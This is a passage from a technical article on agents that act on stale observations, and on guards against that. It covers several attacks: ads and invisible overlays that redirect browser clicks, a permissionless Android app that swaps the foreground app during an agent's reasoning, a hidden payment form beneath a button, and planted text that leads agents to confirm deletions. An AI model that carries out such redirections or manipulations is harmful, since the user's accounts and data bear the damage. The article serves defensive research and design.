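The 0% result counts only misdirected actions, so it does not reflect dropped ones. An agent that never clicked anything would also score 0%. Jiang and colleagues do not report how many tasks the protected agent finished.

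This matters most for the expiry cases. When a login code expires, an unprotected agent submits it and the website rejects it. A protected agent stops before submitting it, which counts as a success for the defence, but the user is not logged in either way. If the page displays a countdown as text, the monitors might log a change every second and stop the agent while the code is still valid.

Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that refreshing advertisements and other changing content can cause unnecessary pauses and alerts, but they did not measure how many. A rough calculation suggests there could be many. Suppose a task takes twenty steps with ten seconds of planning each, and the page makes a logged change at random once every five minutes on average. The agent then has about an even chance of finishing without interruption. If changes come every thirty seconds on average, the chance falls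 to about one in 800.

A builder could have the agent read the page again and make a new plan instead of alerting the user. This would work after an isolated change, such as a pop-up that appears once. It would not help much on a page where a promotion rotates every few seconds, since the page would change again while the agent was planning.

Checking only what matters would avoid most of these stops. For the ticket, that means the price and the Buy button. But somebody has to specify what matters for each action, and a mistake there lets a harmful change through. Researchers have measured this trade-off for database writes, where the conditions are easier to state.

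Jiang and colleagues suggest two other ways to reduce the problem. Website designers can keep buttons in place and separate advertisements from the main controls, which would also help human visitors. This depends on the site's cooperation, so it reduces accidents but doesn't stop an attacker who runs the site. The agent can also observe the page after each action and use a model to check whether the result matches the intended one. This can catch a click that opened an advertisement, which the agent can undo by going back, but it is less useful after a purchase. It also requires another observation and model call at every step, and the model's answer may vary from run to run.

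### Browser features that could close the gap

A program outside the browser cannot remove the last 0.13 seconds of the gap on its own, because the browser controls both the page and the click. Jiang and colleagues therefore propose two browser features.

One option is for the browser to briefly freeze a small part of the page, such as the area around one button, while the agent checks and clicks. The rest of the page would keep running. An advertisement could not slide over the *Forbes* link during the freeze. For the ticket, the frozen area would have to include the price as well as the button.

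The agent could also submit an action together with its precondition. It would ask the browser to click Buy only if the button and the price were still as it saw them. The browser would check this and click in one step, or return an error that specifies what failed so the agent could reread the page. This is optimistic locking applied to a web page. It would help on busy pages, because a change to an advertisement elsewhere would not affect the precondition. A price rise to $550 would still stop the click, but the agent could then see that the new price was acceptable and try again.

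Both features would protect only what the page displays. If the airline has raised the fare on its server but the page still shows $500, the purchase request itself has to include the condition.

Browser developers have built something close to the second idea. Chromium (2025), the open-source project behind Google's Chrome browser, includes code for a built-in agent. Just before each action, this code compares the live page with the agent's last observation and ends the action with an error if the comparison fails. The developers explain in *tool.h* (2025) that the check and the start of the action run without interruption, leaving "no further opportunities for changes to the live browser state". This code was already in version 139, released before Jiang and colleagues published their proposal.

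That promise covers the browser's own state, but the page runs in a separate process, so Chromium makes another check there. If the agent clicks at a position, the code tests whether the element now at that position is the one the agent saw. If the agent selected an element, the code tests whether anything covers the point where the click will land. This second test is necessary because the software often clicks an element by clicking a point inside it, and an overlay can intercept that click even when the agent selected the right element.

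These checks cover elements and positions but not prices or other text. They would catch the *Forbes* advertisement but allow the ticket purchase at $700. They are therefore much narrower than Jiang and colleagues' monitors, and should stop the agent far less often on a busy page. In a note in Chromium, the developers call for further work so that the check does not drop actions unnecessarily.

It is unclear how strictly Chrome enforces the checks for its users. When an element has changed or something covers it, the public code records the mismatch but refuses the action only if a particular setting is on. As of March 2026, Chromium had that setting off by default. The same file also had the main switch for the whole assistant off by default, so the defaults do not show what Google turns on in the finished product. Regardless of this setting, the browser refuses a click at a position if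 it would now land in a different frame (a document embedded in the page). This could stop a click on an advertisement from another site that loads late. According to Chromium's *page_tool.cc* (2025), version 139 made only this frame comparison for clicks at a position. The comparison of elements came later.

When Chromium refuses an action, it returns an error code to the agent, with separate codes for a target that has changed, disappeared or become covered. Jiang and colleagues propose similar errors. After an action, the browser also waits for the page to settle, up to a time limit, before the agent takes its next observation, which should prevent some of the problems caused by parts of a page that load late. However, these features belong to Chrome's own agent and do not give outside agents, such as the ten in the DynWeb test, a way to attach a precondition to a click.

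WebMCP is a proposed web standard that lets a website offer agents named tools, such as one for checking out, so they don't have to find and click the right buttons. Chrome launched an early preview on 10 February 2026, according to the W3C AI Knowledge Representation Community Group, and Chrome for Developers (2026) invites websites to join a public trial that began with Chrome 149. Calling a tool by name avoids most layout problems because the agent doesn't have to click in the right place. But the Chrome for Developers description of WebMCP, last updated in October 2026, doesn't include a way to freeze the page or set a precondition for the action.

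A website could build the precondition into a tool it offers to agents. An airline's purchase tool, for example, might take the highest acceptable price as an input and compare it with the current fare when the tool runs. This could be safer than any check of the page, because the airline knows the real fare. But it relies on the airline to make the comparison honestly, and the attacker in Jiang and colleagues' study controls the website. Sites can also add, replace or remove tools while an agent is working, so the agent's list of tools can go out of date just as a page can.

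The WebMCP draft lets a tool ask the user for input while it runs, according to Chrome for Developers' security guidance. A site could use this to confirm a purchase at the current price. The price might still change while the user decides, so the site would have to check it again after the user answers.

WebMCP may not reach every browser. The Web Machine Learning Community Group's *WebMCP* specification is a draft and is not on the formal standards track of the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), the web's main standards body. In W3C TAG's *Incubation*, a review by the consortium's architecture group, participants noted that Mozilla, which makes Firefox, found the proposal interesting and was following it. WebKit, the project behind Apple's Safari, opposed it.

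## Re-checking the screen on desktops and phones

When an agent operates a whole desktop or phone, other windows and apps can change in ways that a monitor inside a web page cannot detect. The agent usually clicks at a position it picked from a screenshot, and the operating system delivers the click to whatever is there at that moment. If another app has come to the front since the screenshot, that app receives the click, so a tap meant to dismiss a tip in a notes app could confirm a deletion in a photo gallery.

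Xu calls this failure a visual atomicity violation, because looking at the screen and clicking on it are separate steps.

### How long the gap lasts

In April 2026, Xu timed Claude Opus 4.6 on ten desktop tasks from the OSWorld benchmark. The time from screenshot to click averaged 6.51 seconds and ranged from 3.18 to 13.23. Another model, Qwen3.6-plus, once took 35.2 seconds. Qian and colleagues (2026) found average gaps of 4.18 to 15.43 seconds in six agents for Android phones. The gap depended more on the agent than on the task. AutoGLM, the fastest on all three timed tasks, needed 4 or 5 seconds, while Mobile-Agent-v3 needed 11 to 15.

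Most of this time goes to the model's reasoning, so longer reasoning widens the gap. A faster model would narrow it, but the surrounding software also adds delays. *cua-speedrun* (2026), a benchmark of agent speed, reports that in a test environment called Gym-Anything, capturing and transferring a screenshot took about half a second and sending a click took another 0.15 seconds. Even an agent that needed no time to think could be acting on a screenshot more than half a second old.

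Screens can also change between an agent's check and its action when nobody is attacking. Su and colleagues ran an unprotected agent on 100 OSWorld tasks and estimated that 17.4% of its steps involved a stale action. They inferred this from changes on the screen, so the figure may include harmless changes.

### Taps that land in another app

Android isolates apps, so one app cannot normally operate another, and an app needs permission for many sensitive actions. An agent that operates the phone for its user can tap in any app, so its actions can cross the boundary between apps.

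Qian and colleagues showed that an attacker can exploit this with an app that holds none of the permissions that Android classifies as dangerous. The user asks the agent to do something in the attacker's app, and the agent sees an ordinary screen and chooses a sensible tap. While the agent is reasoning, the attacker's app brings a different app to the front, and the tap lands there. With a single tap, the attack worked every time on all six agents. They also tested it on 15 tasks, including taking a photo, sending a text message and uninstalling an app. It succeeded on at least ten tasks with every agent and on all 15 with two.

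The attacker still has to get the app onto the phone and get the user to send the agent to it. Malware scanning may not prevent the installation, since none of the 67 scanners on VirusTotal flagged the test app, which contains no malicious code of its own. Attacks that need several taps are less certain to work, because Qian and colleagues chose target apps that keep their place when the user switches away, and other apps may not.

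Most of the six phone agents read the screen's structure as well as a screenshot. In the browser tests, agents that acted on page elements resisted layout changes, but these phone agents usually convert the chosen element into a position before they tap. The phone then handles the tap as it would for an agent that had seen only a screenshot.

Confirmation dialogs, which are meant to make a person stop and think, were not a sufficient safeguard either, because the agents could press the button themselves. The agents refused to confirm a dialog about deleting files in 59 of 60 trials when it appeared without context, but confirmed it in 34 of 60 when the attacker's app had first displayed harmless-looking text that made a deletion seem expected.

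In *A Systematization of Security Vulnerabilities in Computer Use Agents*, Jones, Severi and colleagues at Microsoft (2025) identify a related weakness in how agents ask users for confirmation. The model usually decides whether an action is sensitive enough to ask about, so it may not ask if it is wrong about what is on the screen. Users who see many requests also get used to approving them. Jones and colleagues recommend that software outside the model enforce the confirmation requirement.

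Limiting an agent to certain apps made the Android attack easier. The restricted agent treated the unexpected app as an error and went straight back to the attacker's app, which could then try again.

Qian and colleagues conclude that Android's app separation and permission system are not enough, and they call for defences that ensure "context integrity" from observation to action. Such defences would at least have to confirm that the app about to receive the tap is the one the agent saw.

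### Interference on a desktop

Xu tested three kinds of interference on a Linux desktop: a new window or notice appearing over the current screen, a hidden window coming to the front, and an invisible layer added to a web page. The table shows the results for Claude Opus 4.6 and for the defence that Xu then built.

| What changed | Clicks redirected without a defence | Clicks stopped by the defence |
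| --- | --- | --- |
| A new window covered the whole screen | 66.7% | 45 of 45 |
| A small notice appeared in a corner | 0% | 45 of 45 |
| A hidden window came to the front over the target | 100% | 45 of 45 |
| An invisible layer covered a button on a web page | 100% | 1 of 45 |

One kind of interference succeeded in every trial against one model, in 57.8% of trials against another, and in none against a third. A low success rate does not necessarily mean that a model is more careful, because the outcome depends on where and when the model clicks.

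All these figures rest on the strong assumption that the attacker already runs a program in the user's session. Such a program can usually read and delete the user's files without an agent's help, so the attacker often gains little by redirecting a click. The attacker may still gain something from accounts the user is logged in to. Jones and colleagues point out that an online service generally cannot tell an agent's click from its user's, so a misdirected payment would look like an ordinary one.

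The Android attack deserves more weight than the desktop attacks that use windows, because Android would otherwise have stopped the attacker's app from reaching its target. The invisible layer is also a wider threat than a moved window, because a hostile website can alter its own page without running anything else on the user's computer.

### Comparing the screen just before the click

Xu's defence takes a new screenshot just before each click and compares it with the one the model used. It drops the action if any of these tests finds a change:

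- The software compares a square of 160 by 160 pixels around the click position and scores the similarity, where 1 means identical. A score below 0.92 stops the click.
- It compares the rest of the screen and stops the click if more than 0.2% of the pixels have changed noticeably.
- It compares the lists of open windows and stops the click if there is a new window with a word such as "alert" or "security" in its title.

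The whole check took less than 0.1 seconds. Xu decided against having a model compare the screenshots because that would take about five seconds, nearly as long as the gap.

The defence stopped the click in all 180 trials in which the change was visible. In 45 of these, which the table does not list, a dialog appeared in the middle of the screen. In another 45, the change was the small notice in the corner, which had not redirected any clicks when there was no defence. Xu counts stopping these clicks as a success, but most or all of them would probably have landed safely, so for an agent's user the stops are closer to needless blocks.

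The window list caught nothing that the picture comparisons missed. It also cannot detect a hidden window coming to the front, because that window was on the list from the start. Only the comparison around the target caught this change, and its margin was thinner than the perfect score suggests. When Xu set the threshold at 0.92, the highest similarity score under attack was 0.63. In later trials, scores reached 0.89, so a slightly less visible change could have passed. Those trials covered only three versions of one task, placing an order in a browser.

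Xu reports no false alarms, but tested for them in only 30 harmless trials on a quiet desktop. If one check in ten raised a false alarm, 30 trials would pass without any about 4% of the time. With a 10% false alarm rate, an agent would finish a task of twenty clicks without interruption only 12% of the time. The true rate may be much lower, but 30 trials are too few to show that.

One result in the table suggests that false alarms occur. The defence stopped only one click on the altered web page, and it did so because an unrelated animation had changed 0.4% of the screen, not because of the invisible layer. Xu acknowledges that this could also happen without an attacker.

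### Changes that leave no trace on the screen

The defence failed against the invisible layer because the button looked identical before and after the change, so a better image comparison would not help. Xu proposes also comparing the page's underlying structure but leaves this to future work. The browser monitors that Jiang and colleagues used would log a new element in the page whether or not it was visible, but they cannot monitor other windows.

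Comparing the screen at two moments does not help if the page was deceptive from the start. Jones and colleagues tested OpenAI's Operator, a browser agent, on a page with a button labelled "Enter the blog". The user had asked for a summary of the latest post, so Operator clicked the button. The button lay exactly over a hidden form from another site, and the click triggered a simulated payment there.

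Jones and colleagues describe this as a TOCTOU flaw because the agent plans from a screenshot of a page that may have changed by the time it clicks. But the trick can work without any such change. If the form is already in place when the agent takes the screenshot, the page is the same at check time and use time, and the agent fails because it can't see what the click will do. Comparing the page at those two times would show no difference, even with access to the page's structure.

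They recommend that the software verify, just before a click, that the visible control matches what the page will do. For payments and account changes, they also recommend requiring the user to log in again, however confident the agent is. OpenAI has since added mitigations to Operator.

A confused deputy is a program that is misled into misusing its authority. *Visual Confused Deputy* (Liu, He and colleagues, 2026) identifies three ways an agent that works from screenshots can become one by clicking the wrong thing: the model misjudges where a button is, malicious software alters the screenshot before the model receives it, or the screen changes before the click.

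The guardrail runs outside the agent. It compares the image at the click position with examples of permitted and forbidden buttons, and the model's written reasoning with examples of safe and dangerous intentions. It blocks the click if either comparison indicates danger. In a test on 260 screenshots from professional software, the best version blocked 87.4% of simulated misplaced clicks and allowed 88.8% of correct ones. The check takes about 14 milliseconds.

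Liu and colleagues designed this method for misjudged positions and, in part, altered screenshots, and did not test it on screens that change before the click. It would probably help little there. It would need a picture taken at the moment of the click, since the agent's own screenshot predates the change. It also checks whether a button looks dangerous, not whether it is the button the agent chose. In 20 test cases with plain buttons such as "Send" and "Confirm", the image comparison missed every dangerous one, while the reasoning comparison caught them all because the text described a harmful purpose. But if a harmful "Confirm" button replaces a harmless one after the agent has decided to click, the reasoning still describes a harmless purpose, so the click could pass both tests.

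### Harmless changes on a busy screen

Xu tested on a quiet desktop, which left open how well a screen comparison works when the screen keeps changing for ordinary reasons. Su and colleagues tried a version that compares the area around the target before each click and lets the agent decide again if it no longer matches. On OSWorld, this reduced stale actions from 17.4% to 12.2% of steps, and the agent completed about as many tasks as before.

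On DynaCU-Bench, a set of web tasks with live dashboards, rotating images and games, the agent's success rate fell from 39.5% to 33.3%. Su and colleagues attribute this to the comparison, which cannot tell a harmless refresh from a change that makes the click wrong. The explanation is plausible, but the drop is only about nine runs out of 147. The unprotected method, which pauses for two seconds after each action, also scored 33.3% when they reran it in different control software. The comparison may therefore have reduced the agent's success rate little or not at all.

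NightWatch is designed to interpret changes on the screen. While the agent works, a small model checks the screen for a fixed set of conditions, such as whether a dialog has appeared, whether the page is still loading, and whether the agent's target is still present and uncovered. NightWatch then applies simple rules to the results to interrupt the agent's reasoning, discard a click whose target has gone, or take the next screenshot as soon as the screen settles. In one run, the agent chose a cyan square in a colour-matching game, but the squares rotated during the 5.8 seconds it took to produce the click. NightWatch discarded the click, which would have hit an orange square.

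On DynaCU-Bench, the target had changed before 15.9% of targeted actions when Su and colleagues turned off the discarding of stale clicks, compared with 3.6% with the full system. The success rate rose from 39.5% without NightWatch to 44.2% with it. That gain is about seven runs out of 147, so it deserves the same caution as the drop for the screen comparison. With a smaller agent model, the success rate did not change.

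NightWatch's OSWorld results are harder to interpret. Stale actions fell to 8.3% of steps, which is two or three per task, yet NightWatch discarded only 0.03 per task. Either the estimate of staleness includes many harmless changes, or NightWatch missed most of the harmful ones. Much of the improvement probably came from its better-timed screenshots, because a screenshot taken after the screen has settled is less likely to go out of date.

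NightWatch has not been tested as a security measure. It checks only what is visible on the screen, so it misses invisible layers, as Xu's comparison does. Its check before a click also takes about 0.25 seconds, during which the screen can change again.

### What to do when the check fails

When a check fails, agents usually take a new screenshot and ask the model again, which starts another gap of several seconds. Chen and Wang (2026), in *One Step, Four Clocks*, tested when retrying works by having an agent click on a moving balloon.

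At two pixels per second, the balloon moved so little that the agent's original click hit it in all 100 trials. When the software detected the movement and restarted the model, the added delay made the agent miss every time. Restarting worked in 99 of 100 trials when the balloon jumped once and then stayed still, and in 98 of 100 when a login code changed once. Restarting is therefore a reasonable response to a single pop-up, but on a screen that keeps moving it can cause a miss when the original click would have hit.

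Chen and Wang's alternative keeps the model's decision and updates only the outdated detail. If the agent has decided to click the balloon, the software finds the balloon's latest position and clicks there. If the agent has decided to enter a login code, the software types the code currently on display. This succeeded in every trial of the balloon and code tests above, and when a banner moved a button. The update took about a millisecond, whereas restarting the model added as much as 6.1 seconds.

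The method works when a button has moved, since pressing it is still the right decision, but not when a share's price has started to fall, since the agent then has to reconsider whether to buy. A developer also has to write the update rule for each kind of task. The method still misses changes that happen after the software sends the click but before the application receives it.

### Matching the signal to the change

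Each kind of change calls for a different source of information, and some of the most useful ones are not on the screen.

| Change | Signal that can reveal it | Main limit |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Another window or app covers the target | The picture around the target, or the identity of the app in front | The picture misses a replacement that looks the same |
| A notice appears away from the target | The picture of the whole screen | Most such changes do not affect the click |
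| A new window opens | The list of open windows | Misses a window that was open but hidden |
| An invisible layer appears in a web page | The page's structure | Covers only the browser |
| The button stays put but a price or signal changes | The value itself, compared with the user's condition | Someone has to state the condition |
| A record changes on a server but not on the screen | The service that holds the record | No check of the display can help |

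An agent that uses both a browser and other programs should re-check at least the image around the target and the structure of the page, since each can reveal changes that the other misses. Checking which app is in front matters most on a phone, where the operating system relies on keeping apps apart. If the agent is about to change a record, even a screenshot taken just beforehand may show an old value, so the service that stores the record has to check that the conditions for the change still hold when it makes the change.

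## Making a write depend on what the agent read

The service that stores a record can test a condition and change the record in one atomic step, which no monitor of a page or screen can do. The agent's software sends the condition along with the write, and the service rejects the write if the condition no longer holds. Databases have offered this for decades, so the harder part is usually choosing a condition that blocks harmful actions without also blocking safe ones.

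### Optimistic locking

Most databases once relied on locks to keep programs from interfering with one another. Kung and Robinson (1981), in *On Optimistic Methods for Concurrency Control*, argued that locking is often unnecessary. If two programs each work on one of *n* records, chosen at random, they need a lock at most about once in every *n* transactions. (A transaction is a group of reads and writes that belong together.) Their alternative lets every program work freely and looks for conflicts at the end:

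1. In the read phase, the program reads whatever it needs and makes its changes on private copies.
2. In the validation phase, the database looks at the transactions that finished in the meantime. If any of them wrote something that this program had read, validation fails.
3. In the write phase, the database makes the private copies public. If validation failed, it discards them and the program starts again.

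In the simplest version, validation and writing form one indivisible step, so no other program can write between the check and the use.

Optimistic locking works best when conflicts are rare. Kung and Robinson calculated that, in a large index, the chance of one insertion forcing another to start again was below 0.0007. The method works less well when read phases are long, because more transactions finish during them, and an agent's planning is in effect a very long read phase. A program that keeps failing validation might never finish, and Kung and Robinson's solution was to lock the whole database until it did. Even so, optimistic locking is usually the better choice for an agent, since a lock taken before planning would make everyone else wait while the agent plans.

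### Version checks in everyday services

Many services offer a simpler form. Each record carries a version number or tag that changes with every write. The writer sends back the version it read, and the service makes the change only if that version is still current. Programmers call the underlying operation compare-and-swap.

A web server can label a resource with a tag called an ETag, and a client can make a request conditional on that tag by returning it in an If-Match header. The earlier HTTP standard, edited by Fielding, describes such conditions as a way to prevent the "lost update" problem, in which one client accidentally overwrites another's work. The current standard (RFC Editor, 2022) requires the server to evaluate If-Match before it carries out the request.

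That requirement binds only servers that choose to support the header, as Thomson (2025) agreed in a discussion among the standard's working group. Strauss explained that a server that issues no ETag for a resource may either ignore If-Match or reject the request. Ignoring the header is more dangerous, because the write succeeds and looks protected. A builder therefore has to test each tool by sending an outdated tag and checking that the server refuses it. The tag must also be "strong", because a weak tag can stay the same even when the data has changed, according to another message to the group, *Re: ETags, If-Match and database versions*.

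Kubernetes, a system for running software across many machines, has built-in version checks. According to its documentation, a client that replaces an object should send back the object's resourceVersion, and the server returns a "409 Conflict" error if that version is out of date. An object that changes often can be hard to update this way, according to the same documentation, even if the other changes are to fields the client isn't editing.

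A client can instead send a patch, which changes only the fields it names. Kubernetes checks the object's version only if the patch includes one. One kind of patch can also include conditions, so a client can raise a counter only if it still has the expected value, even if other parts of the object have changed. Kubernetes has no transaction that covers updates to several objects.

Each of these checks covers one record, whereas Kung and Robinson's validation covered everything the program had read. If an agent reads a budget and somebody cuts it before the agent approves an invoice, a version check on the invoice does not detect the cut.

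### Checking first and writing afterwards

Many tools accept a write with no condition attached. The agent's own software can reread the record and test it before sending the write, but this shortens the gap between check and use without closing it. Zheng and colleagues tested such a pre-check, and it failed whenever they placed a harmful change inside the shorter gap.

A conditional write puts the check inside the update. In a database, the command might be "mark this snapshot as promoted if its validation status is still 'passed'", and the database changes nothing if no record meets that condition. In Zheng and colleagues' tests, the conditional write was also faster, with a median of 0.19 milliseconds compared with 0.30 for reading, checking and writing separately.

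### What to check

In Zheng and colleagues' example, a data snapshot is awaiting promotion. The agent has read that the snapshot passed validation, that nobody has promoted it yet, and that policy allows the promotion. The snapshot's record is at version 17. The system may change while the agent is planning, and the service could use any of three guards against this. A global check blocks the write if anything in the system has changed. A version check blocks it if the snapshot's record has changed. A condition check blocks it only if one of the facts that make promotion safe no longer holds.

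| Change before the write | Version afterwards | Global check | Version check | Condition check |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The snapshot fails validation | 18 | Blocks | Blocks | Blocks |
| Somebody adds an audit note to the record | 18 | Blocks | Blocks | Allows |
| A program writes unrelated telemetry (monitoring data) | 17 | Blocks | Allows | Allows |

Only the failed validation makes promotion unsafe, so the other three blocks in the table are unnecessary. Kung and Robinson wrote that other approaches might be more attractive where the system has information about what the data means, and the condition check uses that kind of information.

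### How often each guard blocks safe actions

Zheng and colleagues measured the difference in a set of experiments called ShiftGuard, published in September 2026 and since revised. They gave each of the sixteen operations, such as restarting a job or granting a role, a list of conditions: the resource is in the right starting state, policy allows the action, the data is intact, and nobody has already made the change. They then paired harmful changes with harmless ones that left similar traces, so a guard could not succeed just by noticing that something had happened.

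Zheng and colleagues saved 3,456 actions proposed by three small open models (Qwen3-4B, Phi-4-mini and Gemma4-8B) and replayed them under every guard, so that each guard was tested on the same set.

They also built the sixteen operations on the PostgreSQL database and ran them with scripted proposals that were always correct for the state the agent had seen. Another program made its change exactly in the gap. A separate checker then examined the database's log to determine whether the result was safe. They tested each guard on 3,520 decisions: 1,600 with a harmful change, 1,600 with a harmless one, and 320 with no change.

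| Protection | Unsafe writes, share of all decisions | Harmless changes that led to a block | Safe completions, share of all decisions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 45.5% | 0% | 54.5% |
| Separate check before the write | 45.5% | 0% | 54.5% |
| Global check | 0% | 100% | 29.0% |
| Version check, with the number held by the software | 0% | 80% | 38.1% |
| Condition check | 0% | 0% | 74.4% |

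The first and third columns depend heavily on the test's design. The 45.5% is the share of decisions in which the experimenters made a harmful change, so it is not an estimate of how often an unprotected agent would go wrong in practice. The version check blocked 80% of the harmless changes because 80% of them touched the record and the rest touched only telemetry.

Safe completion counts any action that ended in a valid state, even if the other program produced that state. The published breakdown implies that such cases add about 20 percentage points to the safe completion rate of each of the three guards. Without them, the agent completed about 9% of the actions under the global check, 18% under the version check and 55% under the condition check. The 55% covers every action that was safe to carry out.

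When the models wrote their own proposals, the three guards again allowed no unsafe writes and kept the same order. Without a guard, Gemma4-31B was unsafe in 41.7% of decisions, the same as the smaller Qwen3-4B, because neither model saw anything that revealed the change. The models' stated confidence separated safe actions from unsafe ones only about as well as chance, and 87% of proposals had confidence in the top tenth of the scale.

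The number of needless blocks depends on how busy the data is. In Zheng and colleagues' stress test with sixteen programs, when 70% of the changes were harmless, agents safely completed 77.8% of attempts under the condition check, 33.5% under the version check and 3.5% under the global check. With one program and 10% harmless changes, the version check needlessly blocked only 0.5% of attempts, but the global check still blocked 93.2% because unrelated setup work kept advancing the counter it relied on.

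The version check is therefore a reasonable guard for a record that rarely changes, and the global check is too coarse for almost any shared system. All the guards had median times well under a millisecond, so speed is not a reason to prefer one over another.

### Who holds the version number

A version check compares the current version with the one the agent read, so the write has to include the earlier version number. Many tools rely on the model to enter it in an "expected version" field. Zheng and colleagues found that 4.9% of replayed decisions were unsafe when the model supplied the number, and none were when the software recorded it at the time of the read and attached it to the write.

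In the snapshot example, the agent reads version 17, but the model miscopies it as 18 in its proposal. If a failed validation has meanwhile moved the record to version 18, the numbers match and the database accepts the promotion, even though the agent never read that version.

The 4.9% of decisions that were unsafe all came from Phi-4-mini. In 43.7% of its proposals, it gave a different version number from the one it had seen, and 14.7% of its decisions were unsafe. Qwen3-4B and Gemma4-8B copied the version number correctly and made no unsafe decisions in that set. A fourth small model, Llama-3.2-3B, was unsafe in 14.8% of decisions in one run and 31.7% in another. Across all the runs, the Qwen and Gemma models, including two larger ones, were unsafe in at most 1.1% of decisions.

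Ordinary software can easily store the number, so there is no good reason to rely on the model to copy it, even though a current frontier model would probably do so correctly nearly every time. The scripted tests never revealed this fault because the scripts always copied the number correctly, so a builder who tests a guard only with scripts could miss it too. Kubernetes requires clients to return resource versions unmodified, and the safest way to comply is to store and return them without passing them through the model.

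The software must also attach the version number that came from the same reading as the values a person or program checked. If it fetches the latest number just before the write and attaches that to a decision based on an older reading, the check will pass even if the values changed between the two readings.

### Conditions that nobody wrote down

The condition check did best in these tests partly because Zheng and colleagues knew all the conditions. When they left out the condition on policy, the guard let through every harmful policy change, and stale readings caused harm in thirteen of the sixteen operations when they left out the one on the starting state.

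A guard can still check a listed condition incorrectly. One version read the policy from a cache (a stored copy) that was slow to refresh, and missed every withdrawal of permission. Another tested the right condition on the wrong resource.

When Zheng and colleagues removed only the condition that the data be intact, it made no difference, because the test for whether the change had already happened caught the same cases. When they removed both, partly completed operations got through. A builder who tries removing conditions one at a time could therefore conclude that two conditions are both unnecessary when at least one is needed.

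They then introduced five hazards that the lists did not cover:

- Something starts to refer to a file that the agent is about to delete.
- An approval expires before the agent grants the role.
- Somebody promotes a newer snapshot from the same dataset.
- Another program starts replacing a credential that the agent is about to replace.
- The quota for extra workers runs out before the agent adds them.

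The condition check let all five hazards through in every trial. The version check stopped the approval, snapshot and credential hazards because those changes also altered the record the agent was writing to. It did so without anybody having to foresee them, which is the main argument for a version check despite its needless blocks. It missed the new reference and the exhausted quota because that information was in other tables. The global check, meant to catch any change anywhere, also missed these two because nobody had connected those tables to its counter.

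### When safety depends on another record

Zheng and colleagues tried adding the missing condition in the case of the deleted file. Their improved command deletes the file only if the reference table contains no reference to it. They ran each version of the command 100 times with a reference already in place, and 100 times while another program was adding one.

| What the deletion tests | Unsafe deletions, reference already in place | Unsafe deletions, reference being added |
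| --- | --- | --- |
| The file's own record | 100 | 100 |
| The record and the reference table | 0 | 100 |
| The same, after taking a lock shared with the other program | 0 | 0 |

The second row fails because, in the database mode they used, a command can work from a snapshot of the data taken when the command began. The new reference had not yet been committed at that point, so the deletion did not take it into account. Although the check and the write were in one command, there was still a gap between reading the table and changing the record.

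The shared lock closes the gap. Both programs have to lock the file's record first, so the deletion waits until the new reference is final before looking for references. The lock raised the median deletion time from 2.10 to 2.31 milliseconds. The larger drawback is that every program that adds references has to take the lock, including programs the agent's builder does not control.

Databases can also check for such conflicts themselves in "serializable" mode, which guarantees the same result as running the transactions one after another. On the sixteen operations, this was as safe as the condition check and completed just as many actions. It took a median of 0.68 milliseconds and had to retry whenever the record changed during the transaction. The builder still has to list the conditions, however. In Zheng and colleagues' tests, the transaction began only after the agent had finished planning,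 so the software still had to reread the record and test whether the action was safe.

### What the agent does after a refusal

When a write is refused, the agent receives an error and decides whether to retry. Zheng and colleagues tested how the error's wording affects that decision in 1,839 cases where a harmful change had occurred and no retry would be safe.

The models retried in 48.2% of cases when the message said only that the version had changed and included data from a possibly outdated copy. They retried in 26.6% of cases when the message included the current state instead, and in 5.2% when it included the current state and said that a required condition had failed. Naming the condition and its present value reduced the rate to 1.6%, but this last drop was smaller than the five percentage points set in advance as a meaningful difference.

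These retries matter more with a version check than with a condition check. If the snapshot has failed validation, a condition check will refuse the promotion however many times the agent retries. A version check will accept the second attempt if the software has obtained version 18 in the meantime, because nothing has changed since then.

The Kubernetes *API conventions* describe a safer response to a conflict. The client should read the object again, compare it with what it had, merge in its changes if the preconditions still hold, and retry with the new version. A tool that automatically retries with the new version but skips the comparison loses the protection of the version check.

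### Re-checking only the reasons for an action

When a write is refused, the agent usually has to plan again, which is slow and often unnecessary. *From Version Conflicts to Decision Conflicts* (Lyu, Ren and colleagues, 2026) describes ATR, a system that keeps the existing plan where it can. The paper distinguishes a version conflict, in which something the agent read has changed, from a decision conflict, in which the change removes the justification for the action.

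In their example, an agent proposes to refund £80 for a defective item and waits for approval. Its refund limit is £100. ATR records the conditions behind the proposal, such as "the refund is within the limit" and "nobody has refunded this order", along with the data each one depends on. When the data changes, ATR follows those links and tests only the affected conditions. It can respond in four ways:

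- It keeps the action if the conditions still hold, as when the limit falls to £90.
- It refreshes details that do not affect the decision, such as a customer's new display name.
- It has the agent plan again if the refund is no longer justified but the task might still be possible, as when somebody corrects the record to show no defect.
- It blocks the action if a critical condition fails, as when the limit falls to £50 or another worker has already paid the refund.

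An ordinary version check would treat all five changes alike. ATR still uses version numbers for the final step. After testing the conditions, it sends the write with the version it has just checked. If the record has changed again, the service refuses the write and ATR repeats the test, which takes a tiny fraction of the time a model needs to make a new plan.

Lyu and colleagues report 210,000 test runs in which ATR made no mistakes. A system with no checks let through all 126,000 unsafe actions, and one that replanned after every version change discarded all 84,000 safe ones. However, the runs repeated only fifteen cases, and none used a language model. The developers wrote the rules that ATR applied, and the same rules defined the right answers. The result therefore shows that ATR follows its rules, but not whether anyone could write complete rules for a real workflow.

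ATR's ability to check only some conditions probably matters less than its ability to keep a plan. In a smaller experiment, it checked an average of 0.6 conditions per change, compared with 6.0 for a version that checked them all. With 4,093 recorded readings, ATR took about 9 microseconds and the full version about 2.6 milliseconds. These times exclude network calls, and both are negligible compared with several seconds of planning. Just before the write, ATR reads the current state of everything the action depends on, so being selective reduces the number of checks at that point but not the number of reads.

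Like every condition check, ATR can miss unsafe actions when its list of what to check is incomplete. When Lyu and colleagues randomly removed the link between a critical piece of data and the action in 1%, 5% and 10% of cases, ATR wrongly allowed 0.95%, 5.05% and 9.97% of unsafe actions, so almost every missing link led to a failure. If a builder is unsure which data a decision used, ATR can link the decision to everything the agent was given. This requires more re-checking and does not help if the condition itself is missing.

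### Choosing a guard for a tool

The choice of method depends first on what the service behind the tool enforces. If the service doesn't accept a version or a condition with a write, the agent's software can only check just before writing, and the builder has to limit the damage some other way.

If the service accepts a version, the number of needless blocks depends on how often the record changes harmlessly while the agent is working. Suppose such changes arrive at random, at an average rate of *λ* per second, and the gap lasts *g* seconds. The chance that at least one falls in the gap is

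1 − e^(−*λg*).

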